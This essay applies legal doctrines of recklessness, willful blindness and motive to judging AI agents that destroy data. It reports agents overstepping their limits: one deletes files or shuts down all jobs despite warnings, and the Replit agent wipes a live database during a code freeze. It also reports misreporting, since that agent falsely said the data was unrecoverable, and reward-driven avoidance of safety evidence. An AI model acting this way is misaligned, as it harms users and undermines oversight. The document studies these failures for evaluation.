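The House of Lords abandoned the rule in October 2003, in *R v G*. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a digest of that month's rulings, two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, thrown them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the buildings next to it and caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realized it might spread, but the judge had to tell the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them. The Lords allowed their appeal and held that a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk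 that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. Failing to see an obvious danger may be stupid or unimaginative, but it should not make someone guilty of a serious crime unless he failed to see it because he had chosen to get drunk.

Diplock's position still has some force. In *Regina v Reid*, a 1992 case about reckless driving, one judge objected to letting a driver "shelter behind his ignorance" of an obvious risk while a driver who had considered the risk went to prison. Crosby would ask whether the defendant could have seen the danger. She would convict a competent adult who is too angry or too absorbed in what he is doing to think about other people, and acquit a child who could not have understood the risk.

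### Accepting the harm

If a German court finds that a defendant saw the danger, it must still decide whether he accepted the harm, which counts as intent (*dolus eventualis*), or trusted that it would not happen, which is only negligence.

The best-known recent case began with a street race in Berlin on the night of 31 January 2016. Two men drove along the Kurfürstendamm, a main shopping street, at up to 170 kilometres an hour and through several red lights, until one of them hit a Jeep and killed its driver (Fox News, *German top court overturns murder verdict in drag race case*). The men faced at most five years in prison if they had been negligent, as Willumat notes in a commentary on the case, but life for murder if they had accepted that someone might die.

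A Berlin court convicted both drivers of murder in 2017. The Federal Court of Justice reversed the verdict the next year because the trial court had not properly justified its finding of intent. A second trial in 2019 again ended in life sentences, according to The Local's *Berlin car racers sentenced to life in prison* (2019). In June 2020 the federal judges upheld the conviction of the man who had hit the Jeep but overturned the other, DW reported.

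One difficulty was that a driver who crashes at that speed may well die too, which suggests that he trusted there would be no crash. The federal court (BGH) answered in *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020) that a driver may accept one kind of accident while trusting that another, more dangerous to himself, will not happen. Fromm, a German lawyer, reports that the judgment drew heavy criticism and that other courts have found only negligence in similar cases. Some critics argued that the driver had accepted a high danger of death, but not a death itself. Every driver who knowingly takes a risk accepts the danger. If accepting a high enough danger were sufficient for intent, German judges would in effect be grading by the size of the known risk.

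For an AI agent, the difference might show in what it writes before it acts. Suppose two agents put the chance of loss at 2 percent. One writes that freeing disk space matters more than the records, and the other writes that there is bound to be a backup. An investigator could rerun both and let them discover that no backup exists. If the first still deletes the folder and the second stops, that is some evidence that only the first had accepted the loss. The Berlin judges could also consider the driver's fear for his own life, but an agent cleaning up a disk usually has nothing comparable at stake.

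The table shows how each system would classify the deletion if its rules applied to the agent. It assumes that the risk was obvious and unjustified, and that ignoring or missing it was a gross deviation.

| The agent's attitude to the risk | Model Penal Code | England under *Caldwell* | England since *R v G* | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw it and accepted the loss | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless | Intentional |
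| Saw it and trusted that a backup existed | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless | Negligent |
| Never thought about it | Negligent | Reckless | Not reckless | Negligent |
| Considered it and wrongly ruled it out | Negligent at most | Arguably not reckless | Not reckless | Negligent at most |

### Evidence that an agent was aware of a risk

The easiest evidence to find is a warning in the agent's input, such as a file named "ONLY COPY". It proves that the information was available, but a model can have a sentence in its input and act as if it were not there. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, records that the model was asked to stop one evaluation job and took down every job on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful. An investigator can delete the warning and run the agent again. If the agent then behaves less carefully, the warning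 had some effect on it. If nothing changes, the agent may have overlooked the warning, or taken it in and not cared.

A sentence in the chain of thought before the command, such as "this may be the only copy, but I'll delete it", is better evidence of recklessness. Even if such text can be trusted, the lack of such a sentence proves little, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its next step. Such a sentence can also mislead, since a model that adds "this could cause data loss" before every deletion, even of empty folders, may only be repeating a phrase.

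An investigator can also stop a copy of the run just before the deletion and ask the model how likely it is that the records will be lost. The answer is more useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 2 percent chance happen about 2 percent of the time. But the question draws attention to the risk. If a passer-by had asked the boys in *R v G* whether the fire could spread, they might well have said yes, even though they hadn't thought of it themselves.

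An investigator can test whether an agent takes account of a risk, without asking it, by varying the stakes. At a 2 percent chance of loss, a $1 search is worth making only if the folder is worth more than $50. The investigator could run the agent many times with folders worth $5, $500 and $50,000, and count how often it searches first. If it searches much more often as the value rises, something in the model is tracking the possible loss. That something might be responding only to a word such as "client", so the investigator should vary the wording as well. Even a clear pattern shows only what the agent tends to do, and the agent may still have missed the danger when it destroyed the records. An agent that never searches, whatever the value, could be unaware of the risk or indifferent to it.

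Developers have begun to report such behavior in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic wrote that its model Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 card that also covers a model called Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the card, analyses of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were "transgressive".

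Knowingly breaking a rule is close to recklessness but not the same, because an agent can know that it is breaking a rule without seeing any danger. For example, it might delete a folder it has no permission to touch while being sure that a backup exists. An agent can also see a danger without breaking a rule, as when it has full permission to delete the folder but knows there is a 2 percent chance of destroying the records. The Model Penal Code makes a similar distinction, since a person who knowingly takes an unjustified risk is reckless even if he does not know he is committing an offense.

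### Knowledge that the agent does not use

Language models have learned a great deal about dangerous commands but often fail to apply it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 328 runs in which an agent with simulated tools took a risky action, and gave models three tests based on each run. In the knowledge test, a model read a short summary and judged whether the action was risky. One summary described a user with a nearly full disk and an agent that deleted files without checking whether they were important. In the identification test, the model judged the full record of the run. In the execution test, it took over just before the risky step and continued the task.

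The models passed the knowledge test more than 98 percent of the time. Their pass rates fell to between 60.3 and 88.4 percent on the identification test, and to between 4.8 and 25.6 percent on the execution test. Generally more capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it.

These figures have limitations. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. Tang and colleagues counted only the highest safety score as a pass on the execution test, and they used another language model to do the scoring. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. The three tests were also separate, so a model that recognized a danger in one may not have noticed it while acting in another.

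Graders need to decide whether knowledge that a model has but does not use counts as awareness. Some English lawyers would have counted such knowledge as awareness in people. Crosby quotes a judge in *R v Murphy*, a reckless driving case, who counted "knowledge which is stored in the brain and available if called upon", since everyone knows that careless driving causes accidents. Glanville Williams also thought that a person can know of a risk without consciously thinking about it while acting.

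For language models, this reading would leave almost nothing for negligence to cover. If passing the knowledge test were enough, nearly every agent in the study would count as aware of nearly every risk, including risks that the same model missed when it could see the whole run. It seems better to require some sign that the information influenced the run. Recklessness also requires more than general knowledge. A model may know that deleting unchecked files is dangerous without recognizing that a particular folder could be the only copy.

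Unused knowledge shows that the agent could have noticed the danger. Crosby discusses Birch's suggestion that the morally important question is whether the defendant would have acted the same way if he had seen the risk. This is easy to test with an agent. When Tang and colleagues added general safety guidelines to the agents' instructions, the share of fully safe runs rose from 18.3 to 55.2 percent for Claude 3.5 and from 9.1 to 53.6 percent for GPT-4o. In the runs that became safe, the original fault looks like inattention. In the runs that stayed unsafe, the agent may have been indifferent or may have missed the danger even after the reminder.

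### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He had been building an app with the agent for nine days, and the database held business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that he had told the agent to freeze all code changes and to show him every proposed change before making it.

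The agent may get a different grade for the lack of permission than for the loss of the data. Lemkin's instructions are fairly good evidence that the agent was at least aware of a risk that it had no permission. They are much weaker evidence of whether it expected to destroy anything valuable. If it mistook the live database for an empty test copy, it could have knowingly broken the freeze but been at most negligent about the data.

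The agent afterwards told Lemkin that it had "panicked", and it called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgment. A prosecutor might use such a statement from a human employee as a confession, but it is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin's question already stated that the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The model could produce a fitting apology from those words alone. A model also explains an earlier command by generating new text from the conversation, without a dependable record of the process that selected the command. People often say they "panicked" when they apologize for such mistakes.

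The agent also wrongly claimed that the data could not be recovered. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes, and Replit did recover the data. The false claim is a good reason not to rely on what the agent said about its own state of mind, though it does not prove that the agent was trying to deceive Lemkin. The commands it ran before the deletion, the results it read and any reasoning it wrote at the time are better evidence than its later account.

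### A standard of care for machines

Calling an agent negligent means comparing its care with someone else's, and the Code uses a reasonable person in the actor's situation. But an ordinary person may not know what an empty backup directory means, while most language models can explain it. Lawyers noticed a similar problem with *Caldwell*, under which an expert who saw a danger that an ordinary person would have missed could escape conviction because the danger was not "obvious".

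A competent professional is a better comparison when the agent is doing a professional's job. A company that asks an agent to clean up a server relies on it to work as carefully as a system administrator would. But an administrator may reasonably skip comparing ten thousand file names with the backups if it would take an hour. An agent that could do it in seconds for a few cents would not have that excuse.

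A third possibility is to compare the agent with similar models, preferably with what they can do when reminded to be careful. If the standard were their usual behavior, hardly any agent in Tang and colleagues' study would have been negligent, because even the best model acted completely safely in only about a quarter of its runs. With the safety guidelines, the pass rate rose from 15.6 to 69.2 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but only from 4.9 to 16.5 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore often have done better than it did, but there is much less reason to think that Llama could have.

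An investigator could use the professional standard to decide whether the work was good enough, and the comparison with similar models to decide whether the agent could have done better. If it could not, the main mistake was giving it the job. Ignoring the child's limits in *Elliott v C* was unjust because she faced a criminal conviction. The agent faces no conviction, but an engineer who attributes its failure to carelessness may spend weeks rewriting its instructions when the company needs a more capable model.

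## Deliberate ignorance

A person who suspects a fact can deliberately avoid confirming it and later say truthfully that he did not know. Lawyers call this willful blindness. Many crimes require knowledge, so without a special rule a drug courier could escape conviction by never looking inside his suitcase.

### Jewell's car

The leading American case concerns Jewell, who drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. The jurors could have decided that he was lying, or that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to suspect what was in it, and avoided finding out so that he could deny responsibility if he was caught. The trial judge told them that they could convict him in either case, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. In *United States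 v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) wrote for the majority that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things without being absolutely certain of them.

Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The judge had not told Jewell's jury to require awareness of a high probability, or to acquit a defendant who honestly believed there were no drugs in the car. Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The Ninth Circuit's model jury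 instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now includes both safeguards.

The Code's rule applies to existing facts, while knowledge of a future result still requires practical certainty. If the agent with the full disk thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the folder is the only copy, it therefore "knows" that the folder is the only copy, but it is only reckless about the client losing the records.

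### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court adopted a stricter test in 2011, in *Global-Tech v. SEB*. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using a model sold in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he did not find SEB's patent. The case was civil, but the justices took their test from criminal law. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha had done both, and Justice Alito could think of no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except to be able to plead ignorance later.

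A reckless person need only be aware of a substantial risk, which may be far below a high probability, and need not try to stay ignorant. The lower court had ruled against Pentalpha for "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The justices rejected that standard because someone can be indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid learning about it.

The table shows how both rules apply to the question of whether the agent knew the folder was the only copy, assuming that taking the risk was a gross and unjustified departure from proper conduct.

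| The agent's state of mind before it deletes the folder | Model Penal Code | *Global-Tech* |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the chance at 20 percent and avoids the list of backups | Reckless | Reckless |
| Puts the chance at 90 percent and never thinks of checking | Knowing | Reckless |
| Puts the chance at 90 percent and avoids the list of backups | Knowing | Willfully blind, which counts as knowing |
| Has strong evidence that there is no backup, but believes there is one | Not knowing | Not knowing |

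### Is it as bad as knowing?

Kennedy dissented again in *Global-Tech*. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie under oath is no worse than a lawyer who avoids learning that the client is lying. He suggested that the answer might depend on why the second lawyer stays ignorant.

Kennedy cited a 1994 article by the philosophers Douglas Husak and Craig Callender, who object to the doctrine on two grounds. They argue that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one only if he stays ignorant to have a defense against blame. They also argue that even if he is equally culpable, a court that convicts him under a statute requiring knowledge punishes him for something the legislature did not prohibit. David Luban, whom Kennedy also cited, would ask whether the person would have gone ahead if he had known.

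Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, defends the willful ignorance doctrine but considers it only partly justified. He argues that people have a duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they do something that may be criminal. Someone who foresees the risk, knows that he could investigate it and decides not to has breached that duty, and if he then goes ahead, he is also reckless. Together, the breach and the recklessness can make him as culpable as a person who knew, provided both show disregard for the same rights and interests. The duty does not hold if investigating would be too burdensome or harmful. Sarch also refuses to treat willful ignorance as a substitute for purpose, because a person who avoids knowing about a harm has not made the harm his aim.

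Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, accepts that the two faults can add up, but worries that the theory could treat most recklessness as knowledge. Someone who sets fire to a building without being sure that it is empty could nearly always have looked first, so the theory might count him as knowing that people were inside unless he had checked every room. Child also thinks that hiding from a decision to break the law differs from making it, even when the two are equally bad, and that the law should therefore give willful ignorance its own name.

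Child's first objection is especially serious for AI agents, because they can often check a fact in seconds. If every neglected check counted as willful blindness, hardly any agent would be merely reckless, so a grader needs *Global-Tech*'s requirement that the avoidance be deliberate. The objection about statutes matters less, because a grader can call an agent willfully blind without pretending that it knew.

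### People who would rather not know

Economists have studied this kind of avoidance in the laboratory. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one player chose between option A, which paid that player $6, and option B, which paid $5. In the basic game, a second player got $1 under A and $5 under B. Seventy-four percent of the choosers gave up a dollar and picked B.

In another version, a coin toss determined whether the second player's payments stayed the same or were swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but about half did not. When A hurt the second player, only 37 percent of choosers picked B. Everyone who didn't look picked A, while three-quarters of those who looked picked B. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to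 themselves or to others.

Clicking a button, however, takes a little effort and delays the payment. In a comment on the experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) therefore had people open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much work as finding out. Fifty-three percent still chose not to know, and the share of fair choices fell from 78 to 22 percent. Only 27 people made these choices, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But *Ignorance by choice*, a later meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, found the same tendency among 6,531 participants, about 40 percent of whom avoided information they could easily have had.

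It is less clear why people avoid the information. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible mechanisms: worrying about looking bad, changing one's view of what is socially acceptable, and expecting to feel guilty. An AI agent might behave the same way without any of them.

### Language models and safety evidence

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, ran a similar experiment on four language models. Each model had to decide whether to launch a system, such as one for health care or fraud detection, and could inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and a halted launch earned nothing.

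In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when it was free and created no obligations. A charge of 60 points cut their inspection rates to between 18 and 72 percent, which looks like an ordinary attempt to save points. Tafveez then made the evidence free again but added a duty to deal with any problem, which could lead to delay or cancellation. OpenAI's o3 inspected only 40 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspected 90 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still always inspected. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86 percent.

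Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting their points, not avoiding the duties that come with knowing. This does not clear o3 of willful blindness, because a manager who skips a safety check for fear that bad news would stop a launch is also protecting a reward. Skipping the check resembles Jewell's refusal to look if bad findings would cancel the launch. But if merely requesting the evidence could cancel it, whatever the evidence showed, the model may only have been avoiding that loss.

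Other results count against a general habit of avoidance. In the main experiment, raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent increased inspection by 13 to 21 points for three of the models, and Opus 4.8 nearly always inspected. A model that wanted to avoid bad news should have inspected less often as the chance of a problem rose. No model explained a skipped inspection as a wish to stay ignorant, but this is weak evidence because Tafveez's coding rules put any explanation that compared costs and benefits in a different category.

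### How an agent could avoid knowing

An agent might skip a file that it expects to forbid its plan. Leaving the file unopened may not be enough to show deliberate ignorance under *Global-Tech*, which required active efforts to avoid the truth. A search command written to exclude policy files would be stronger evidence. Inattention is also a serious explanation. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions where agents would find them. On a set of software-repair tasks, two models failed to acknowledge the solution in more than 96 percent of the cases where they found one but did not use it. If agents overlook files that would help them, they can presumably also overlook a file that forbids their plan.

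An agent could also avoid asking a question because the user might say no. But agents often fail to ask or stop even when they have nothing to gain from ignorance. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) hid the task description, and in some responses the agent noted that it was missing and went ahead anyway. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents were correct in 80.6 percent of cases where they should have acted, but in only 59.1 percent of cases where they should have held back.

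Avoidance is easier to recognize when an agent hands the suspicious step to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job. Suppose the first agent suspects that the folder is the only copy and tells a subagent to delete it without mentioning the suspicion. This is close to what Pentalpha did with its lawyer. Knowledge spread over several agents raises further problems, but here the first agent has the suspicion, and the log records its instructions to the subagent. An investigator can check whether the first agent leaves out warnings more often than it leaves out other details of similar length.

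### A test for avoidance

Suppose a policy file determines whether an agent may delete a folder, and the agent loses nothing by opening it. An investigator can vary the probability *q* that the file forbids the deletion by changing the hints the agent sees beforehand. Three imaginary agents each value a permitted deletion at 10 and leaving the folder alone at 0.

- The careful agent values a forbidden deletion at −20, whether or not it has read the file.
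- The indifferent agent values any deletion at 10.
- The avoiding agent obeys a prohibition that it has read, but values a deletion at 10 if it has not looked.

The value of reading the file is what the agent can expect if it reads, minus what it can expect if it doesn't. For the avoiding agent, this is

10(1 − *q*) − 10 = −10*q*

The value of reading the file is zero for the indifferent agent, so that agent might skip it for no particular reason. The investigator can fix this by adding something useful to the file, such as a list of commands worth 2 to any of the agents. The table shows the value of reading with the list included.

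| Chance that the file forbids the deletion | Careful agent | Indifferent agent | Avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 percent | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| 60 percent | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| 90 percent | 3 | 2 | −7 |

Only the avoiding agent stops reading as a prohibition becomes more likely. A wish to save effort would not explain this pattern, because opening the file takes the same effort in every row. If the careful agent counted that effort as a loss of more than 3, it too would skip the file at 90 percent, but it would then leave the folder alone, whereas the avoiding agent would delete the folder. An inattentive agent would miss the file about equally often in every row.

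The investigator could then offer a second folder of the same size that the agent is free to delete. A prohibition on the first folder would no longer be inconvenient, so an agent that had been avoiding the file should start reading it again. As another check, the investigator could have the agent decide whether to open the file before it learns which folder it will need to delete. *First Show Me the Money* similarly varied when people in a game like Dana's learned the payoffs.

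Luban's question is also easy to test. The investigator shows the prohibition to a copy of the agent. If the copy stops, ignorance affected what the original did. If the copy deletes the folder anyway, and the original had skipped the file mainly when a prohibition was likely, the original seems to have skipped it to avoid a record of having known. In that case, on Luban's view, the original is as culpable as an agent that knew.

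### Convenient beliefs

An agent can also read everything available and still convince itself that its plan is harmless, as Mythos 5 may have done when it concluded that it was still in a simulation. The legal test fits such cases badly because the agent has not refused to inquire. If it actually believes that a backup exists, the Model Penal Code's exception for actual belief prevents a finding of knowledge. The agent may still be negligent, or reckless if it remained aware of a serious risk.

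The wording of a model's reasoning will not always show whether its belief was honest. When Tafveez's models launched a system after inspecting the evidence, another model classified 98 to 99 percent of their explanations as rationalizations, including a correct explanation by o3 that a mislabeled setting was harmless.

An investigator would learn more by holding the evidence fixed and changing which conclusion is convenient. The investigator could give the agent two tasks with the same log entry, an old one about a backup. In the first task, the agent could finish at once if the backup exists, and in the second, the backup's existence would create more work. If the agent concludes that the backup exists far more often in the first task than in the second, convenience is affecting its conclusions. To test whether the agent believes the backup exists, the investigator could ask it to restore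 a file from that backup and see whether it relies on the backup or immediately looks for another source. An agent that relies on the backup probably believed what it wrote, however biased its reasoning. Negligence is then usually the right grade, because a person can also reason wishfully without noticing.

### Could training produce avoidance?

Many agents learn partly from rewards for completing tasks. Suppose a completed task earns 10 points, and the automatic grader deducts 20 only if the log shows that the agent read a prohibition and ignored it. If half of all policy files forbid the task, an agent that reads and obeys them earns 5 points on average, while one that never reads them earns 10. Training would then favor not reading, even if no developer wanted that result. If the grader instead deducted 20 for every forbidden act, whether or not the agent had read the file, an agent that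 never read would average 0, less than the 5 earned by reading and obeying, so training would favor reading.

Real training could plausibly have such effects, but the experiments above do not establish that it does. Tafveez's four models always looked at the evidence when looking was free and had no consequences, although the experiment explicitly offered it to them. Agents rewarded mainly for finishing tasks would probably do poorly at holding back, as the agents in *AgentAbstain* did, but those agents may also have simply failed to notice that information was missing.

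A trained habit of never opening policy files would not be willful blindness, because the agent need not suspect anything about the file in front of it. It would be different if the agent opened policy files that probably permitted its plan and skipped the ones that probably forbade it. It would then have to estimate what a file said before deciding whether to read it, and that estimate could meet *Global-Tech*'s requirement of belief in a high probability.

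## Why motive does not decide guilt, and where it counts

The orthodox rule is that motive, a person's further reason for doing what he intends to do, is irrelevant to criminal liability. Courts deciding guilt rarely ask questions like Justice Kennedy's about why a lawyer stays ignorant of his client's lies. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) cites several standard statements of the rule, including Glanville Williams's remark that a crime committed "from the best of motives" is still a crime.

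If a man gives his dying wife a fatal dose because she begs him to, he intends her death, just as a hired killer intends his victim's. Both have committed murder under the Model Penal Code's general definition. A Michigan jury convicted the doctor Jack Kevorkian of second-degree murder even though he said he was ending a patient's suffering. According to *Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law* (Segev, 2025), prosecutors seldom bring murder charges for euthanasia, and Kevorkian won several acquittals before his conviction.

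### The protest at Wethersfield

In *Chandler and Others v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962), the House of Lords applied the rule to six supporters of the Committee of 100, which campaigned against nuclear weapons. They had planned to enter an air base at Wethersfield in Essex and ground its aircraft for about six hours. The Official Secrets Act made it a crime to enter such a place "for any purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State". The defendants wanted to call evidence that nuclear weapons endangered Britain and that grounding the aircraft would therefore benefit the country. The trial judge refused to hear it, and the Lords upheld the convictions.

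Lord Radcliffe held that nuclear disarmament was the protesters' motive and obstructing the airfield was their purpose. Lord Reid said during the argument that a spy could otherwise escape conviction by showing that he only wanted money. Nobody doubted that the protesters were sincere, but Lord Hodson said their beliefs could count only toward a lighter sentence.

The judges found it harder to decide the case of a man who runs onto an airfield to stop a plane because he knows there is a time bomb on board. Lord Radcliffe thought him innocent, since his direct purpose was to prevent a disaster and the obstruction was only a means. But the protesters' obstruction was also a means, to publicity. Lord Devlin objected that this reasoning treats purpose and motive as the same thing. He would have asked whether the obstruction, with all its foreseeable consequences, was actually harmful to the state.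 He still upheld the convictions, because he took the state's interests to be those set by its current defense policy.

### Reasons for the rule

*The Continued Relevance of the Irrelevance-of-Motive Maxim* (Rosenberg, 2008) discusses three reasons the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen gave in 1883 for treating motive as irrelevant to guilt. First, a house burned down on purpose is the same loss whether or not the public sympathizes with the arsonist. Second, motives are usually mixed and nearly impossible to establish precisely. Third, because of these problems, judges would avoid applying a rule about motive even if the law contained one. Stephen's example was "malice", which ordinarily means wickedness, but courts presumed it whenever someone did wrong intentionally.

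The American legal scholar Jerome Hall wanted criminal prohibitions to be clear in advance, and thought they would become vague if jurors had to sort good motives from bad. He conceded that we cannot judge a killer morally without knowing whether he killed out of greed or to pay for his sick wife's operation. When someone steals bread to feed his family, he wanted prosecutors to drop the case or judges to suspend the sentence.

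Segev adds that people would have more reason to hide their true motives if good ones could save them from conviction. Someone with a good motive can also be mistaken about the facts and do great harm, which the law still has reason to prevent.

### Is burglary an exception?

Under the traditional definition, a person who breaks into a house at night in order to steal is a burglar, even if he finds nothing worth taking, but a person who breaks in only to get out of the rain is not. The jurist John Salmond therefore counted burglary as an exception to the rule that motive does not decide guilt. Hall replied that planning to steal is another intention, and that the motive is whatever makes stealing attractive. A burglar is guilty whether he steals out of hunger or for adventure.

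Williams used the word "motive" more loosely. A man pulls a trigger to shoot his victim, shoots him to kill him, and kills him to get him out of the way. For Williams, each intention is the motive for the one before it. The philosopher Douglas Husak argues that the rule that motive does not decide guilt is overstated on any plausible definition of motive, because forgery, kidnapping and several defenses depend on why a person acted. Defining motives as the reasons the law ignores would make the rule true but empty. *The Rhetoric of Motive and Intent* (Binder, 2002) presents the same dilemma, that the rule is inaccurate if motives are desires and trivial if they are the mental states that offenses and defenses leave out.

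Rosenberg tries to avoid the dilemma with Hall's definition. An intention is directed at an event that the person wants to bring about, while a motive is what makes the event desirable to him. Revenge, for example, is what the victim's death means to the killer, not a further event that follows it. On this view the rule has no exceptions apart from certain hate crimes. The definition is coherent, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily call motive, such as a killer's aim of inheriting his uncle's money.

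Antony Duff reads the rule as a division of labor in which legislatures decide which reasons matter when they define crimes, and courts ignore the rest. Rosenberg objects that this is a different principle from the one Stephen and Hall defended. Duff's reading is still a more accurate description of what courts do than the bare claim that motive is irrelevant.

Defenses fit Duff's description well. Self-defense and necessity excuse or justify some harmful acts because of the reason for them, and Segev notes that such defenses sometimes require the person to have acted for the right reason. Even then, only part of the explanation matters legally. In Hall's example, a man can stop a knife attack only by killing the attacker. It makes no difference to his defense whether he hated the attacker or the attacker was his beloved son.

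Motive can also be evidence of intent. Rosenberg imagines a police officer who pulls the trigger of his gun during a safety lecture and kills a teacher he knows. If he only wanted to demonstrate the safety catch, the death was an accident. If he stood to profit from her death, jurors may suspect he staged the accident. But prosecutors don't have to prove a motive. In 1991 the California Supreme Court accepted that a premeditated killing can be first-degree murder even when only the killer knows the reason.

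### Hate crimes

In 1989 Todd Mitchell, a young Black man in Kenosha, Wisconsin, urged a group to attack a passing white boy, and they beat him into a coma. The maximum sentence for the battery was two years. Wisconsin law raised it to seven because Mitchell had selected the victim for his race, and the judge gave him four. Wisconsin's supreme court struck the law down for punishing motive, but in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Court noted that judges had traditionally considered motive in sentencing, and accepted that a state could reasonably think bias crimes do more harm because they may provoke retaliation and unrest.

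In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a man who had fired shots into a Black family's home pleaded guilty to a firearms offense with a ten-year maximum. The judge found it more likely than not that he had acted out of racial bias and sentenced him to twelve years under the state's hate crime law. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction, must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. New Jersey had called the bias a sentencing factor, but the Court held that the rule applied because the finding raised the maximum. A motive that does this therefore needs the same proof as an element of the crime.

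Even then, legislators have to decide how large a part bias must play in causing the conduct. Simons, in *Hate Or Bias Crime Laws*, asks whether it should be the only cause, the main cause, or just a cause without which the person would not have acted. A mugger, for example, might choose a victim partly out of prejudice and partly because the victim is carrying an expensive phone. Dimock and Al-Hakim (2012), in *Hate as an Aggravating Factor in Sentencing*, consider the objection that heavier sentences for hate are disproportionate, and conclude that most replies to it fail.

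### The broadcaster

*R v Steane* (1947) shows what can happen when a court sympathizes with a motive that is not part of the offense. Steane, a British actor living in Germany, made broadcasts for the Nazis during the war. He said he did so because they had threatened him and his family. The charge required an "intent to assist the enemy". The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, and held that jurors must acquit if they are left in doubt about that intent.

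Duff thinks courts can acquit defendants they sympathize with by describing their intentions in terms of their motives, and *Steane* seems to be an example. The result is still defensible on a narrow reading of intent. If the broadcasts had been useless to Germany but had kept his family safe, Steane would presumably have made them anyway, so helping Germany was not his purpose. But he may well have known that they would help, and Devlin's reading of "purpose" in *Chandler* covered results a person knows will probably follow. A duress defense would have dealt with the threats more directly, without changing what "intent" means.

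The case also supports Stephen's warning about proof. *New Light on Steane's Case* (Rubin, 2003) presents evidence, some of it from the security service MI5, that casts serious doubt on Steane's credibility and leaves his wartime loyalty unclear.

### Motive in sentencing

A court that ignores motive when deciding guilt can still consider it when sentencing. In England and Wales, every murderer receives a life sentence, and the judge sets the minimum term they must serve before they can be considered for release. The starting point for that term is 15 years for many adult murderers, but normally 30 for someone who kills for money. A murderer's belief that the killing was an act of mercy counts in their favor, so a contract killer and a husband who gives a fatal dose out of mercy may spend very different lengths of time in prison for the same crime.

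In *Motive's Role in Criminal Punishment*, Hessick (2006) proposes extending this approach so that the motive for any crime could raise or lower the sentence. She argues that punishment would then fit blame more closely, and that it would be more uniform because the law would state in advance which motives aggravate a crime and which mitigate it. A published list would partly answer Hall's worry about vagueness, but defendants would also learn from it which motives to claim.

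Husak goes further, because he thinks motive should also matter to guilt. He calls it "monstrous" to convict someone of the law's most serious crime for helping a suffering spouse to die. The legal scholar Gregory Antill makes a similar case by comparing Kevorkian with the police officer who killed George Floyd. Kevorkian meant to cause death but wanted to end suffering. The officer may not have meant to kill. But Antill argues that if the officer never considered the danger because Floyd's life mattered too little to him, he could be more culpable than a typical intentional killer.

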